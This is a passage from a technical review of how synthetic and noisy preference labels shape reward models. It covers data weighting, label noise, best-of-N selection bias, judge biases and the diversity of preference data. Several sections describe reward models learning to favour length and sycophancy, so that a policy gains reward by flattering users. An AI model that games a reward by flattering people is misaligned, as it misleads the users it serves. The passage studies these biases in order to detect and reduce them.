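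Single steps predict the result of a whole training run poorly, and the method did significantly worse when Driss and colleagues looked only one or a few steps ahead. They typically follow the effect of the weights through 5 to 10% of the run at a time, adjust the weights, and continue. After several complete runs, the weights are ready to be used to train a final reward function.

Their largest source of doubtful labels was Arena, a site where users compare answers from chatbots, with 155,577 pairs. The trusted set held 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and programming, labelled by people with relevant qualifications or by whether the answer was correct. On another 6,796 such pairs, weighting gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than training on all Arena pairs equally. Without weights, the loss was barely below 0.693, the loss from giving each answer a 50% chance, so the model had learned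 almost nothing from the Arena pairs about expert preferences in these subjects.

The best competing method, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619. It estimates how much each pair contributes to performance on the trusted set and removes those that contribute least. It worked best when it kept 90% of the pairs. When it kept only 10%, its loss was 1.02, much worse than random guessing, and two similar methods exceeded 1.7. The shorter answer won in 81% of the pairs that one of those two methods kept, compared with 40% of all Arena pairs. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward function then learned to judge by length. So harsh selection can create a new spurious feature even with a large trusted set.

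### Mixing human and machine labels

Driss and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the Arena pairs. It agreed with the users on 68% of them. Some of the remaining 32% probably reflect disagreement between people rather than errors by the model.

They then trained on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 machine labels for other pairs, and on both together. The trusted set for this experiment was 3,000 Arena pairs with difficult, specialised prompts. When all pairs counted equally, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on unseen pairs of this kind and the machine labels alone gave the highest, so adding the machine labels to the human ones increased the loss. With learned weights, the machine labels alone came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture did better than the human labels alone.

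This is direct evidence that a synthetic label's value depends on how training uses it. But the test set had only 547 pairs, and the project had 48,000 human labels, including the trusted ones.

The weights also worked for other models and data, which reduces the computation the method needs. Driss and colleagues trained a simple formula with 4,609 parameters to predict a pair's weight from a numerical representation of its text. They trained it using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, and it improved models with up to 7 billion, including on Arena pairs that were not used to train the formula.

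### How small a trusted set can be

Driss and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, four trusted examples can be enough to remove a systematic error caused by doubtful labels. They consider linear regression on numerical labels, where half of the doubtful labels are right and the other half share the same error. Training on all the doubtful labels and then on the trusted examples never removes this error, however many doubtful labels there are. Training only on the subset of doubtful examples that gives the lowest loss on the trusted examples does remove it as the number of doubtful examples grows.

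The number is so low because only two features matter in this setting. Every subset produces a pair of weights for those features, and four examples are enough to distinguish good pairs from bad ones fairly well. Preferences about text involve many more features. The proof also requires enough correct labels among the doubtful ones. Since a label's weight can't be negative, the method can ignore a wrong label but can't reverse it. If a teacher makes the same mistake on every pair that tests a feature, no choice of label weights will recover the right answer.

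In practice, the trusted sets held thousands of pairs, and even those could be too small. When Driss and colleagues weighted all 155,577 Arena pairs towards the 3,000 specialised ones, the first few adjustments lowered the loss on unseen pairs, but later ones overfitted the trusted set. This is unsurprising, since there were over fifty adjustable weights for each trusted pair. They used another 100 labelled pairs to decide when to stop adjusting.

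One experiment is more encouraging for smaller projects. With 33,000 Arena pairs as a base, Driss and colleagues divided a limited number of science and programming pairs between steering the weights and ordinary training. At every budget, from about 1,700 pairs to 6,796, the best split used 250 for steering and the rest for training. So 250 trusted pairs can be enough to steer the weights, at least when the training data includes well over a thousand similar pairs. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 would be enough without those similar pairs.

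A trusted set can also be large enough but represent the wrong people. If specialists who like terse answers labelled it, the method will give less weight to labels from ordinary users who prefer fuller ones, just as it did to pairs that Arena had flagged as the work of bots, because it can't tell a mistake from a difference in taste. And if no trusted pair compares summaries that differ in their false statements, the trusted labels can't show which doubtful labels on that point deserve weight.

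## Whether synthetic labels repeat the bias of the rule that selected them

Label accuracy doesn't show whether a teacher's errors are random or biased. Two teachers can both label 85% of pairs correctly, one making random errors and the other favouring long responses. A larger dataset compensates for the random errors, but it reinforces the preference for length that the student learns from the second teacher. Some selection rules raise label accuracy while making this bias harder to detect.

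### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Suppose a teacher gives the labels that people would give, except that it reverses 15% of them at random. If people prefer A to B with probability p, the teacher's label favours A with probability

0.15 + 0.7p

If 15% of labels are reversed at random, a label is still more likely to favour A whenever people prefer A more than half the time, but it carries less information. Near a tie, its Fisher information falls to (1 − 2 × 0.15)² = 0.49 of the original, so the same precision takes about twice as many labels. The loss is greater for lopsided pairs. If people would split 95 to 5, a label for the less popular response is over three times as likely to be a reversal as a real preference, and only about 15% of the information is left.

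Random reversals also shrink the margins. A true margin of 2.9 looks like 1.5, however many labels there are. When the reversal rate ε is known, a change to the loss fixes this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for direct preference optimisation:

[ (1 − ε) × (loss with the label as given) − ε × (loss with the label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

On average this equals the loss on the unreversed labels. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero. The guide puts most human labelling noise between 5% and 20%. But a single rate is only an approximation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so the right correction varies from prompt to prompt.

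Consistent mistakes, unlike random ones, do not average out as labels are added. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers human labellers whose condition while they work biases their judgement, and gives an example in which this bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model that is a margin of 0.12. With 100 labels the standard error of the margin is 0.2, so nobody would notice the bias. With 100,000 it is 0.006, and the fitted reward function contains a preference that came entirely from the labellers' condition. So human labels can have this problem too, especially when labellers share working conditions.

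Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate the two kinds of error for pseudo-labels. They look at the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters. If training uses m pseudo-labels and no human ones, the expected squared error of the gradient is

B² + s²/m

where s² is the variance that one pseudo-label contributes, and B is the distance between the average gradient under the teacher's labels and under human labels. More pseudo-labels shrink the second term and leave B² as it was.

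### An example with quality and length

An invented example shows how selection affects the two errors. People care only about quality, which has a standard deviation of 1 across responses. Length is unrelated to quality and also has a standard deviation of 1, in suitable units. The teacher's score is

quality + 0.5 × length

For two random responses, the difference in the teacher's scores correlates at 0.89 with the difference in quality and at 0.45 with the difference in length. If all the quantities are normally distributed, two differences with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The teacher's highest and lowest scores among 64 responses differ by an average of 4.7 standard deviations, and the probabilities of agreement for those pairs follow from that gap.

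| Pair | Preferred response is better | Preferred response is longer | Average lead in quality | Average lead in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 85% | 65% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best and worst of 64 | nearly 100% | about 95% | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Selection has made the labels almost perfectly accurate, but it has also produced a dataset in which the longer response nearly always wins. Researchers who checked the pseudo-labels against human judgement would find 15% of the random pairs mislabelled and almost none of the selected ones. They might conclude that selection had solved the problem and miss the bias towards longer responses.

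A linear student that sees quality and length exactly, with a small penalty on its weights, learns the teacher's weights on quality and length, in the ratio 1 to 0.5, from either random or selected pairs. If a person then relabels every pair, a student trained on the random pairs learns to ignore length, because length no longer predicts the label. A student trained on the selected pairs still learns the 1 to 0.5 ratio, because the bias is in the choice of pairs and the person finds almost no labels to correct.

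The student can also end up more biased than its teacher, because quality is harder to recognise than length. Suppose the student's estimate of length is exact, but its estimate of quality has a random error as large as the spread in quality itself. The student's best-fitting weights on quality and length are then equal, whereas the teacher gave quality twice the weight of length. This also happens when the pairs are chosen at random, as long as the teacher labels them.

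The same problem limits methods that use human labels to correct a teacher. In the approach called prediction-powered inference, the teacher also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and the disagreements provide an estimate of its bias. Subtracting the whole estimate removes the bias on average. But Frankel and colleagues prove that the squared error then never falls below S/n, where n is the number of human labels and S the variance that the teacher's labels cannot explain. Their own method applies only part of the correction, ideally the fraction

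B² / (B² + S/n)

If S is 1 and B is 0.1, the fraction is 50% with 100 human labels and 91% with 1,000, so a project with few labels should tolerate more of its teacher's bias. This assumes that the human-labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs come from the same distribution, but best-and-worst pairs are distributed differently from ordinary human-labelled ones. If people labelled the best-and-worst pairs too, they would agree with the teacher almost every time, so B would be close to zero and the method would have almost nothing to correct.

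### The spacing of the scores

A selection rule affects the reward function even when every label is right. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the exact reward function learned in a simplified case. The chosen response is the best of N draws from the base distribution (the distribution of responses before selection). The rejected response is a separate draw from the same distribution, so it can occasionally be better than the chosen one.

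Take two responses, y and y′. The dataset contains the pair with y chosen in proportion to P_best(y) × P_base(y′), and the reverse in proportion to P_best(y′) × P_base(y). The ratio of the two gives the odds that y is the one marked as preferred, and the Bradley-Terry model reproduces these odds exactly if

r(x, y) = log[ P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x) ] + a constant for each prompt

The next step is to find P_best. Let F be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the share that scores strictly lower. For y to be the best of N, all N draws must score no higher than y, and at least one of them must be y. Without ties, the probability of this is

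P_best(y | x) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

When no single response is very likely, F and F⁻ are almost equal, and the expression is close to N × F^(N−1) × P_base(y | x). The learned reward is then

r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) log F + a constant

The true reward now matters only through the order in which it ranks the responses. With N = 8, moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile adds 7 × log(0.9/0.5) = 4.1 points, and moving from the 90th to the 99th adds 0.7. The second step would still add only 0.7 if it were the one people cared about most, for instance because it removed the last false statement from a summary.

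If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the formula becomes (N − 1) log[F/(1 − F)], and the spacing changes:

| Improvement, with N = 8 | Rejected response drawn at random | Rejected response is the worst of another eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10th to 50th percentile | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 0.7 | 16.8 |

Best-of-N choice depends only on the ranking of responses, which both rules preserve, so the spacing between scores doesn't affect it. The spacing does matter in reinforcement learning, where the policy maximises an average score. For example, a policy might be able to answer a prompt in one of two styles. The safe style always gives a response at the 90th percentile, while the risky one gives a response at the 50th or the 99th with equal probability. Measured from the score at the 50th percentile, the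 average with randomly drawn rejections is 4.1 for the safe style and 2.4 for the risky one. With worst-of-eight rejections the averages are 15.4 and 16.1, so the risky style scores higher, even though both rules rank individual responses the same way.

The policy can even reproduce the selection rule. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If π₀ is also the base distribution, β is 1 and the rejected responses are random draws, the best policy has exactly the distribution of the best of N responses. Pace and colleagues set β to 0.05. With that value and N = 8, the policy's responses would be distributed like the best of 141.

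Real datasets usually take both responses from the same N candidates. The chosen response then always beats the rejected one, so the best-fitting margins are infinite and there is no formula for the scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the reward functions are bounded, the learned margins approach those of the simplified case as N grows. Their upper bound on the difference shrinks like 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is chosen at random from the remaining candidates, and exponentially when it is the worst candidate. The constants in these bounds are unknown, so the table shows the shape of the effect but can't be used to predict a particular reward model's scores.

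Their theorem also assumes that the true reward selects the responses. The proof uses only the ranking of the responses, so it would also work for a teacher that gives each response a score. Given enough pairs, the student would then recover the teacher's ranking perfectly. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't analyse a biased teacher. The inference fits the example of quality and length, in which a student with unlimited data learns the teacher's ratio of 1 to 0.5. It doesn't strictly cover the teacher in *West-of-N*, which never scores responses individually.

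### Repeated rounds

If a student inherits its teacher's bias, using it as the next teacher might make the bias worse. Pace and colleagues tried this on the Reddit summaries. After training the policy, they ran their method again on its new responses, with the latest reward model as the teacher. Over the rounds, the gain in accuracy on held-out human labels shrank, though this doesn't mean that accuracy fell below where it started. Meanwhile, the summaries that the reward function picked out of 64 kept getting significantly better, according to the paper's evaluation.

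Accuracy fell in the single-round experiment that paired the best response with a random one, although the win rate rose. The drop was slightly larger on held-out pairs with high-confidence human labels, from 78.0% to 76.1%, so the decline wasn't limited to pairs that were hard to judge.

Pace and colleagues again have a benign explanation, which is that the reward function gets better at ranking the policy's own summaries, and the held-out human pairs don't resemble those. A reward function has limited capacity, so it makes sense to use it on the kind of text the function will score.

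The reward function may instead have drifted towards something that the teacher and the automatic judge both reward more than people do. The example with quality and length shows how this could happen. When the student that weights the two equally, because it measures quality poorly, picks the best of 64 responses, its choice is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With no weight on length, it would reach 1.66. But a judge that, like the teacher, adds half a point for each unit of length gives the biased student's choice an average of 2.03 and the unbiased student's 1.66, so measured quality rises even though true quality falls.

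More rounds of training could add to the drift. The weights on length and quality stay equal if every round uses the same pretrained features, but the weight on length relative to quality doubles with every round if each new student makes its own errors in estimating quality. Both results assume training on pseudo-labels alone. Pace and colleagues kept human pairs in every round, which should limit the drift.

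The choice of judges makes it less likely that the synthetic labels repeat the selection rule's bias, but doesn't rule it out. The small judge model was trained on held-out pairs, but these came from the same pool of labellers, and both the judge and the reward function are T5 models. GPT-4, the second judge, had no part in the labelling. Neither judge can replace people comparing the chosen summaries, and the paper reports no such comparison.

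### From judge to reward model

The most direct evidence that a judge's bias reaches the reward model comes from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). The judge was Gemma, an open language model from Google, and its instructions were based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The reward model was a weighted sum of readable criteria, so anyone could inspect what it had learned. Although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, meaning that it raised a response's reward.

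Sycophancy can get a positive weight in a sum like this even if it isn't preferred for its own sake. If friendly answers tend to be sycophantic and no other criterion captures friendliness, some of the weight for friendliness will go to sycophancy. Whatever the cause, a policy trained on the reward would gain points by flattering people. The paper forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviour and negative weights on desirable behaviour, and the other results stayed much the same. This works for criteria on the list, and the paper argues that a bias outside the list is also harder for such a reward model to learn.

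Other work finds biases in finished reward models without tracing them to a particular judge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models. They found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. They also found newer problems, including a preference for the style of particular language models. One would expect this preference if pseudo-labels passed on a judge's preferences, but it could also come from the responses in the training data.

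Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated single features by having a language model rewrite a response with more of one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed in little else. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three language models used as judges.

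The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons, though some of this is noise because each pair had only three human votes. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference. The language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. A project that used one of these judges as its teacher would therefore start with a strong bias that its own labellers might not share.

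The training data of the four reward models explains part of the result. When only one of two responses had a list format, that response was preferred in 65.5% of cases. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, so the reward models had turned a slight preference in the data into a much stronger one. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human, so their study provides less evidence about the biases that judges pass on. It does show reward models amplifying a bias in their training data, whoever made the labels.

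Self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour its own responses, is a particular worry when a model labels its own pairs. *UDA* (2025) measured it on a set of difficult prompts by comparing each model's rating of its own answers with the ratings from other judges. The values ranged from −38% to +90%, with negative values meaning that a model underrated itself. A self-labelling project therefore can't assume the size or direction of the effect.

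*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem in evaluation. When a student model is trained on data generated by one model and judged by a related model, the student picks up the generator's bias and the judge gives it a higher score. The generator and judge count as related if they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. The paper finds this bias harder to detect than other biases of language models used as judges.

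Choosing the teacher with the highest accuracy doesn't avoid these problems. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of the four judge models it compared lacked the other three's preference for length, and warns that agreement with people can hide such peculiarities. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, argue that a model that scores its own responses amplifies its biases, and they give the judge outside evidence through tools such as web search before it picks the best and worst of five responses. A search can expose a false statement, but it doesn't show how much people mind a long answer. For language tasks, GPT-4o both judged the responses and checked the finished pairs, so its biases could pass both steps.

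### What speaks for synthetic labels

Defenders of self-labelling can accept most of this and still think the gains outweigh the bias. Their best argument is that the gains seem to come largely from new responses. When Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare policies directly, the policy trained with best-and-worst pairs beat one trained with all the human labels and another trained with pairs labelled by PaLM 2. Human labels on text the policy never writes have their own bias, because the reward function has to extrapolate from them to the text the policy does write.

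They can also point out that much of a teacher's error is random with respect to the features the student uses. If the teacher misjudges a summary because of an odd turn of phrase, and the student has no feature for such phrases, the mistakes cancel out over many pairs. The students in *West-of-N* matched or exceeded their teachers' accuracy on the summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, even though they were at a disadvantage because they scored responses one at a time. This is consistent with the errors cancelling out, although the students also trained on the original human pairs.

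Confidence filters also help with random errors, but they are less useful against consistent ones. In the example with quality and length, a filter keeps the pairs with a large gap in the teacher's score, and in those pairs the preferred response is especially likely to be the longer one. *West-of-N* reports that labels became more accurate as N grew to 64, but that doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4 checked the labels, and human checkers could well have reported the same improvement, since selection in the example produces nearly perfect labels along with the bias.

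Synthetic pairs can also reduce a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the label. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall score on a standard test hardly changed. Most of the improvement was on two features, vagueness and jargon.

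Disagreement with human preferences rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. Before the extra training, these reward models preferred sycophantic responses less often than people did, and preferred lists about as often. The response with the feature was the rejected one in every new pair, so the new pairs pushed the models further from human preferences. Here too the selection rule passed on a bias, this time from the designers' assumption that the models favoured these features too much.

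If a project's labellers really prefer longer summaries, a student that learns this preference from a teacher has learned something true rather than a bias. The invented example defines length as irrelevant, but in a real project someone has to find out whether it matters by asking people to compare summaries that differ in length and little else.

### An experiment that could separate bias from gain

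None of these studies traces a known bias from the teacher through the selection rule and the reward model to a policy and then has people judge the result, although the parts for such an experiment exist.

Frankel and colleagues trained with a teacher whose bias they could set, and compared settings of 0 and 0.5. A researcher could do the same with length bias by adding a chosen multiple of response length to the scores of an otherwise good teacher. Each version of the teacher would label random pairs and best-and-worst pairs from the same pool of fresh responses, and a student would train on an equal number of each. Another group of students would need to train on pairs that people had selected from the same responses. Asking people only to check the teacher's pairs would not be enough, because in the example they would change almost nothing.

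Two tests would then distinguish the explanations. The first would use pairs that differ only in length, built as Bharadwaj and colleagues built theirs, to measure how much of the planted bias each student had absorbed. In the second, people would compare the responses that different students pick out of 64, with the two responses matched for length. A student's advantage is a real gain from fresh responses if it remains after length matching and doesn't depend on the strength of the planted bias. If the advantage instead grows with the planted bias under an automatic judge and disappears with human judges, it comes from reproducing the teacher's bias.

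Any automatic judge in the experiment would need a control. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, uses a judge from neither student's model family as its control. It reports a bias only if a judge differs from the control in the predicted direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

The human part would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two students' choices. A project with 1,000 labelled pairs would have to collect more than three-quarters as many again to find out whether its synthetic data can be trusted.

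## What diversity in synthetic preference data would require

"Diverse" preference data can refer to the differences between paired responses, the range of prompts and quality levels, the independence of the judges' mistakes, or the variety of people whose preferences the labels represent. Each property needs its own measurement, and having more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, a reward function trained on 1,000 synthetic pairs, covering 1,000 topics, written by thirty models and labelled by ten judges, can still learn about nothing except length.

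### New directions of difference

Suppose 1,000 preference pairs cover hundreds of subjects, such as taxes, soup and chess, in many writing styles. In every pair, the preferred answer is 100 words longer than the other, and both contain the same number of false statements. If the two features are length in hundreds of words and number of false statements, every difference vector is (1, 0). Despite the variety of the texts, every pair therefore provides the same information for fitting a linear reward function on these features.

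The spread of the difference vectors shows the problem:

M = (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ) / n

The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is the average squared difference between paired responses along the direction in which they differ least. Here the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and another 1,000 pairs of long and short answers would leave the zero unchanged. Adding 100 pairs of equally long answers in which the rejected one has an extra false statement (z = (0, −1)) to the original 1,000 changes the eigenvalues to 0.91 and 0.09. If the true weight on false statements is −2 and people label the new pairs, the standard error of that weight is about 0.3. The original pairs were consistent with any value of it. The added answers don't have to match in length, because the original pairs already determine the weight on length. If their difference vectors were (1, −1), the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.08.

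This measure works only for a short list of features on comparable scales. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. A more practical measure compares the training pairs with pairs of responses that the policy writes. For any direction v, it is the average of (v · z)² over the training pairs divided by the same average over the policy's pairs. A ratio near zero means that the policy's responses differ along v, but the training pairs hardly test that difference.

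The usual way to get varied responses is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this does little to vary the values that responses express. They had 21 language models write sets of four responses to everyday requests and used a judge based on GPT-4o to classify them. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. Yet the 15,000 people they surveyed in five countries differed widely on these values. Someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss may want an answer that draws on their faith, but preference labels can't show this if none of the candidate responses does so.

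The figures rose to 60% and 53% when the prompt told a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, without naming any particular value. The resulting sets of responses also improved all four methods that Zhang and colleagues used to adapt a model to such preferences. One model with this instruction did better than ordinary sampling from 21 models. The experiment tested the adapted models, not reward functions, but missing comparisons limit both.

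In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained on roughly the same number of pairs. They built several datasets from the same set of about 60,000 prompts, with one pair per prompt, and varied how they picked the two responses from a pool written by 30 models. The table shows the gain over the same untrained starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

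| How each pair was chosen | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Policy trained with DPO, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Always the same two models, one small and one large | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Two responses that both probably rank near the top | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Best and worst response | +0.318 | +0.111 |

Always pairing the same two models gave the reward model little more than a third of the gain from random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. The difference vectors suggest that if every pair contrasts a small Qwen model with a large one, a reward function could fit the labels by recognising the larger model's style. But some of the loss may come from wrong labels, because this dataset always counted the larger model's response as preferred, while a language model judged the pairs in the other datasets.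 The same narrow dataset produced the best policy with DPO but did much worse with two other policy training methods, so how much diversity a dataset needs depends on what it will train.

### Prompts and quality levels

Synthetic preference data needs new prompts when the same difference between two answers is good in one context and bad in another. For example, extra length may improve an explanation but worsen the answer to a yes-or-no question. The data also needs answers at a range of quality levels, because a reward function trained only on pairs of excellent and terrible answers may be unable to rank two decent ones. Both kinds of diversity are easy to measure by sorting the pairs into a table by prompt source and quality gap, then looking for empty or crowded cells.

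Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used such a table in *One Model to Critique Them All* to build training data for ToolRM, a family of models that judge tool use, in which a language model calls software functions, for instance to look up a flight. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Take tasks with known correct function calls from seven public datasets, and have five language models answer each task.
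2. Score every answer from 0 to 1 with a fixed rule. An answer with duplicate calls or the wrong number of calls gets 0. Otherwise the score depends on how many of the arguments match the correct ones. Drop a task if every answer is perfect or none is.
3. Pair answers to the same task that have different scores. The gap between the scores measures how clearly one is better.
4. Group the pairs by source dataset and by gap, using ten bands of width 0.1. Within each group, put the most complex tasks first, counting the calls and arguments in the correct answer.
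5. Fill the quota by taking the small groups whole and dividing the remaining places equally among the large ones, starting with the most complex tasks.

If three groups contain 100, 1,000 and 5,000 pairs and the quota is 1,500, this procedure takes 100, 700 and 700 pairs from them, respectively. Random selection would take about 25, 246 and 1,230, so the largest group would supply over 80% of the data.

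With 30,000 pairs, a model trained on the balanced selection judged 71.9% of test pairs correctly in both orders, against 67.2% with random selection and 57.6% before training. Random pairs provided about two-thirds of the total gain. The rest of the gain can't be credited to balance alone, because random selection also lowered the average complexity of the tasks from 5.8 to 4.4. Complexity may well matter more than variety here. Li and colleagues found that 40,000 pairs gave worse results than 30,000, even though they covered more distinct tasks, and attribute this to the easier tasks that a larger quota lets in. Most projects also need a teacher to guess which answer people would prefer, a problem that the fixed scoring rule avoids.

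Other comparisons at a fixed size support the same conclusion. *R3* (2025), which trained reward models on 14,000 examples, reports that random selection consistently did worse than selection for diversity. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, reward models trained on pairs of two probably strong responses did worse than those trained on random pairs. The difference was 0.054, well above the 0.02 that they treat as meaningful. None of these datasets is small. Dividing 1,000 pairs among seven sources and ten bands would leave about 14 pairs per group, so a project with few labels would need fewer groups.

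### Judges whose errors are not shared

Several judges are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose k judges score each pair, every judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

s² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With m independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal shows that the k judges are worth

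m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the figure above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Two judges with a correlation of only 0.2 already reach that level.

Measuring the correlation between judges' errors requires human labels, because agreement between judges doesn't show whether they are both right or both wrong. If two judges each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, they will both be wrong on 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.6 this rises to 13.6%, so 200 human-labelled pairs would contain about 27 shared mistakes on average instead of 8. Careless human labels make the estimate too high, since a misclick can make both judges look wrong.

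Using judges from different companies seems an obvious way to get independent errors. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, provide indirect evidence on whether mixing sources reduces bias. They took a dataset of about 15,000 human-written answers and made versions with answers written by language models. One version used a single Llama model, and another used four models, including that one. They trained Llama models on each version, then had them compare summaries that people and different models had written of 100 news articles. The table shows two measures of bias, and zero means no bias on either. Self-preference is the judge's average preference for summaries by its own original version, minus its preference for the others. The second measure is the judge's preference for machine-written over human-written summaries.

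| Training answers written by | Self-preference, 8B judge | Self-preference, 70B judge | Machine over human, 8B judge | Machine over human, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| Four models | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.608 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

(8B and 70B are the judges' sizes in billions of parameters, and the source models were of similar size to the judge.)

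Training on answers from four models lowered self-preference more than training on answers from one, but human answers lowered it much further. The last column, which shows the preference for machine writing, matters more for a panel of judges. The 70B judge's preference barely changed when its training answers came from four models instead of one. Models from different companies may share that preference, and if they do, putting them on the same panel would not cancel it out.

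The study tested fine-tuned language models as judges rather than reward models fitted from few pairs, and its training data contained single answers instead of preference pairs. Schaffelder and Gatt also point out that mixing sources changes the answers' style and the safety training behind them, so the results don't isolate the effect of diversity.

### Differences among people

Suppose 70% of people want brief answers and 30% want full ones. A single reward function fitted to all their labels scores brief answers 0.85 higher. If the candidates are otherwise equal, best-of-N selection then gives everyone a brief answer. The minority's labels reduce the margin but don't change which answer is selected. With more labels, the estimate of 0.85 would be more precise, but the minority would still get brief answers.

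A dataset with one label per pair can't show whether there is a minority with different preferences. If 70% of labels favour the brief answer, 30% of people may firmly prefer longer answers, or everyone may lean slightly towards brief ones and choose inconsistently. Two different people would agree 58% of the time in either case (0.7² + 0.3²). Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two cases, because people with firm preferences always repeat their earlier answer, whereas inconsistent people do so only 58% of the time. Measuring this kind of diversity therefore requires, at minimum, labels from identified people, with some questions repeated and some pairs labelled by more than one person.

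More people can make a single reward function worse. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, kept the number of robot-control pairs fixed and drew the labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. As the number of people grew, the performance of robots trained on an ordinary reward network fell sharply. PrefMoE's own performance stayed nearly level. It replaces part of the network with four "experts" and computes the reward of a clip as

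r = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄

where each r is one expert's reward and the weights g, which add up to 1, come from a further network that looks at the clip. With 10 people there was hardly any difference between the two methods. With 100 people, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on the walking and running tasks, against 77.4 for the same network with a single expert. On manipulation tasks with labels from 10 people, the averages were 74.6 and 73.4. (For one of the two maze tasks, the paper's text and its table disagree about which method won.)

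But the weights depend on the clip, not the person. If 70 people prefer one clip and 30 prefer the other, PrefMoE still gives each clip a single reward, with the higher one going to the majority's choice. It handles conflicting labels better than an ordinary network, perhaps because different experts specialise in different kinds of behaviour, but it can't give two people different rewards for the same behaviour.

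*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) does adapt to the person. A language model receives up to eight labelled pairs from one person along with a new question, and learns to favour the answer that this person would choose. It learns this from simulated people, whose pairs are labelled by a language model using a written description of each person. For general questions, there were 1,500 simulated people of different ages, regions and genders. The model learns from the synthetic pairs how preferences can vary, then uses a few real pairs to infer what kind of person it is answering.

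Diverse synthetic preference data requires variety between responses and consistency within each simulated person. A small model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical, and raising the temperature only lowered this to 0.94. Asking first for different viewpoints on the question and then for an answer from each viewpoint lowered it to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

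The simulated people's preferences were inconsistent because their descriptions left out too much. Someone whose description didn't mention diet might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a description didn't determine a choice, Singh and colleagues had the language model choose at random and add a sentence to the description that would justify the same choice later. The average entropy of the labels fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly like going from a 66 to 34 split to a 97 to 3 split when the language model labels the same pair repeatedly. They also regenerated the data if the simulated people disagreed too much, because the model being trained needs some common patterns to learn from.

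In a test with 50 real people and 11 questions, participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time. This shows that preferences learned from simulated people can carry over to real ones, at least on everyday topics. The paper's two ablations vary the amount of data and the number of labelled pairs per person, so they don't show how much variety or consistency contributed. A randomly chosen preference is consistent once the model writes it into a person's description, but that doesn't show how common it is among a project's own users.

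### Where coverage and reliability conflict

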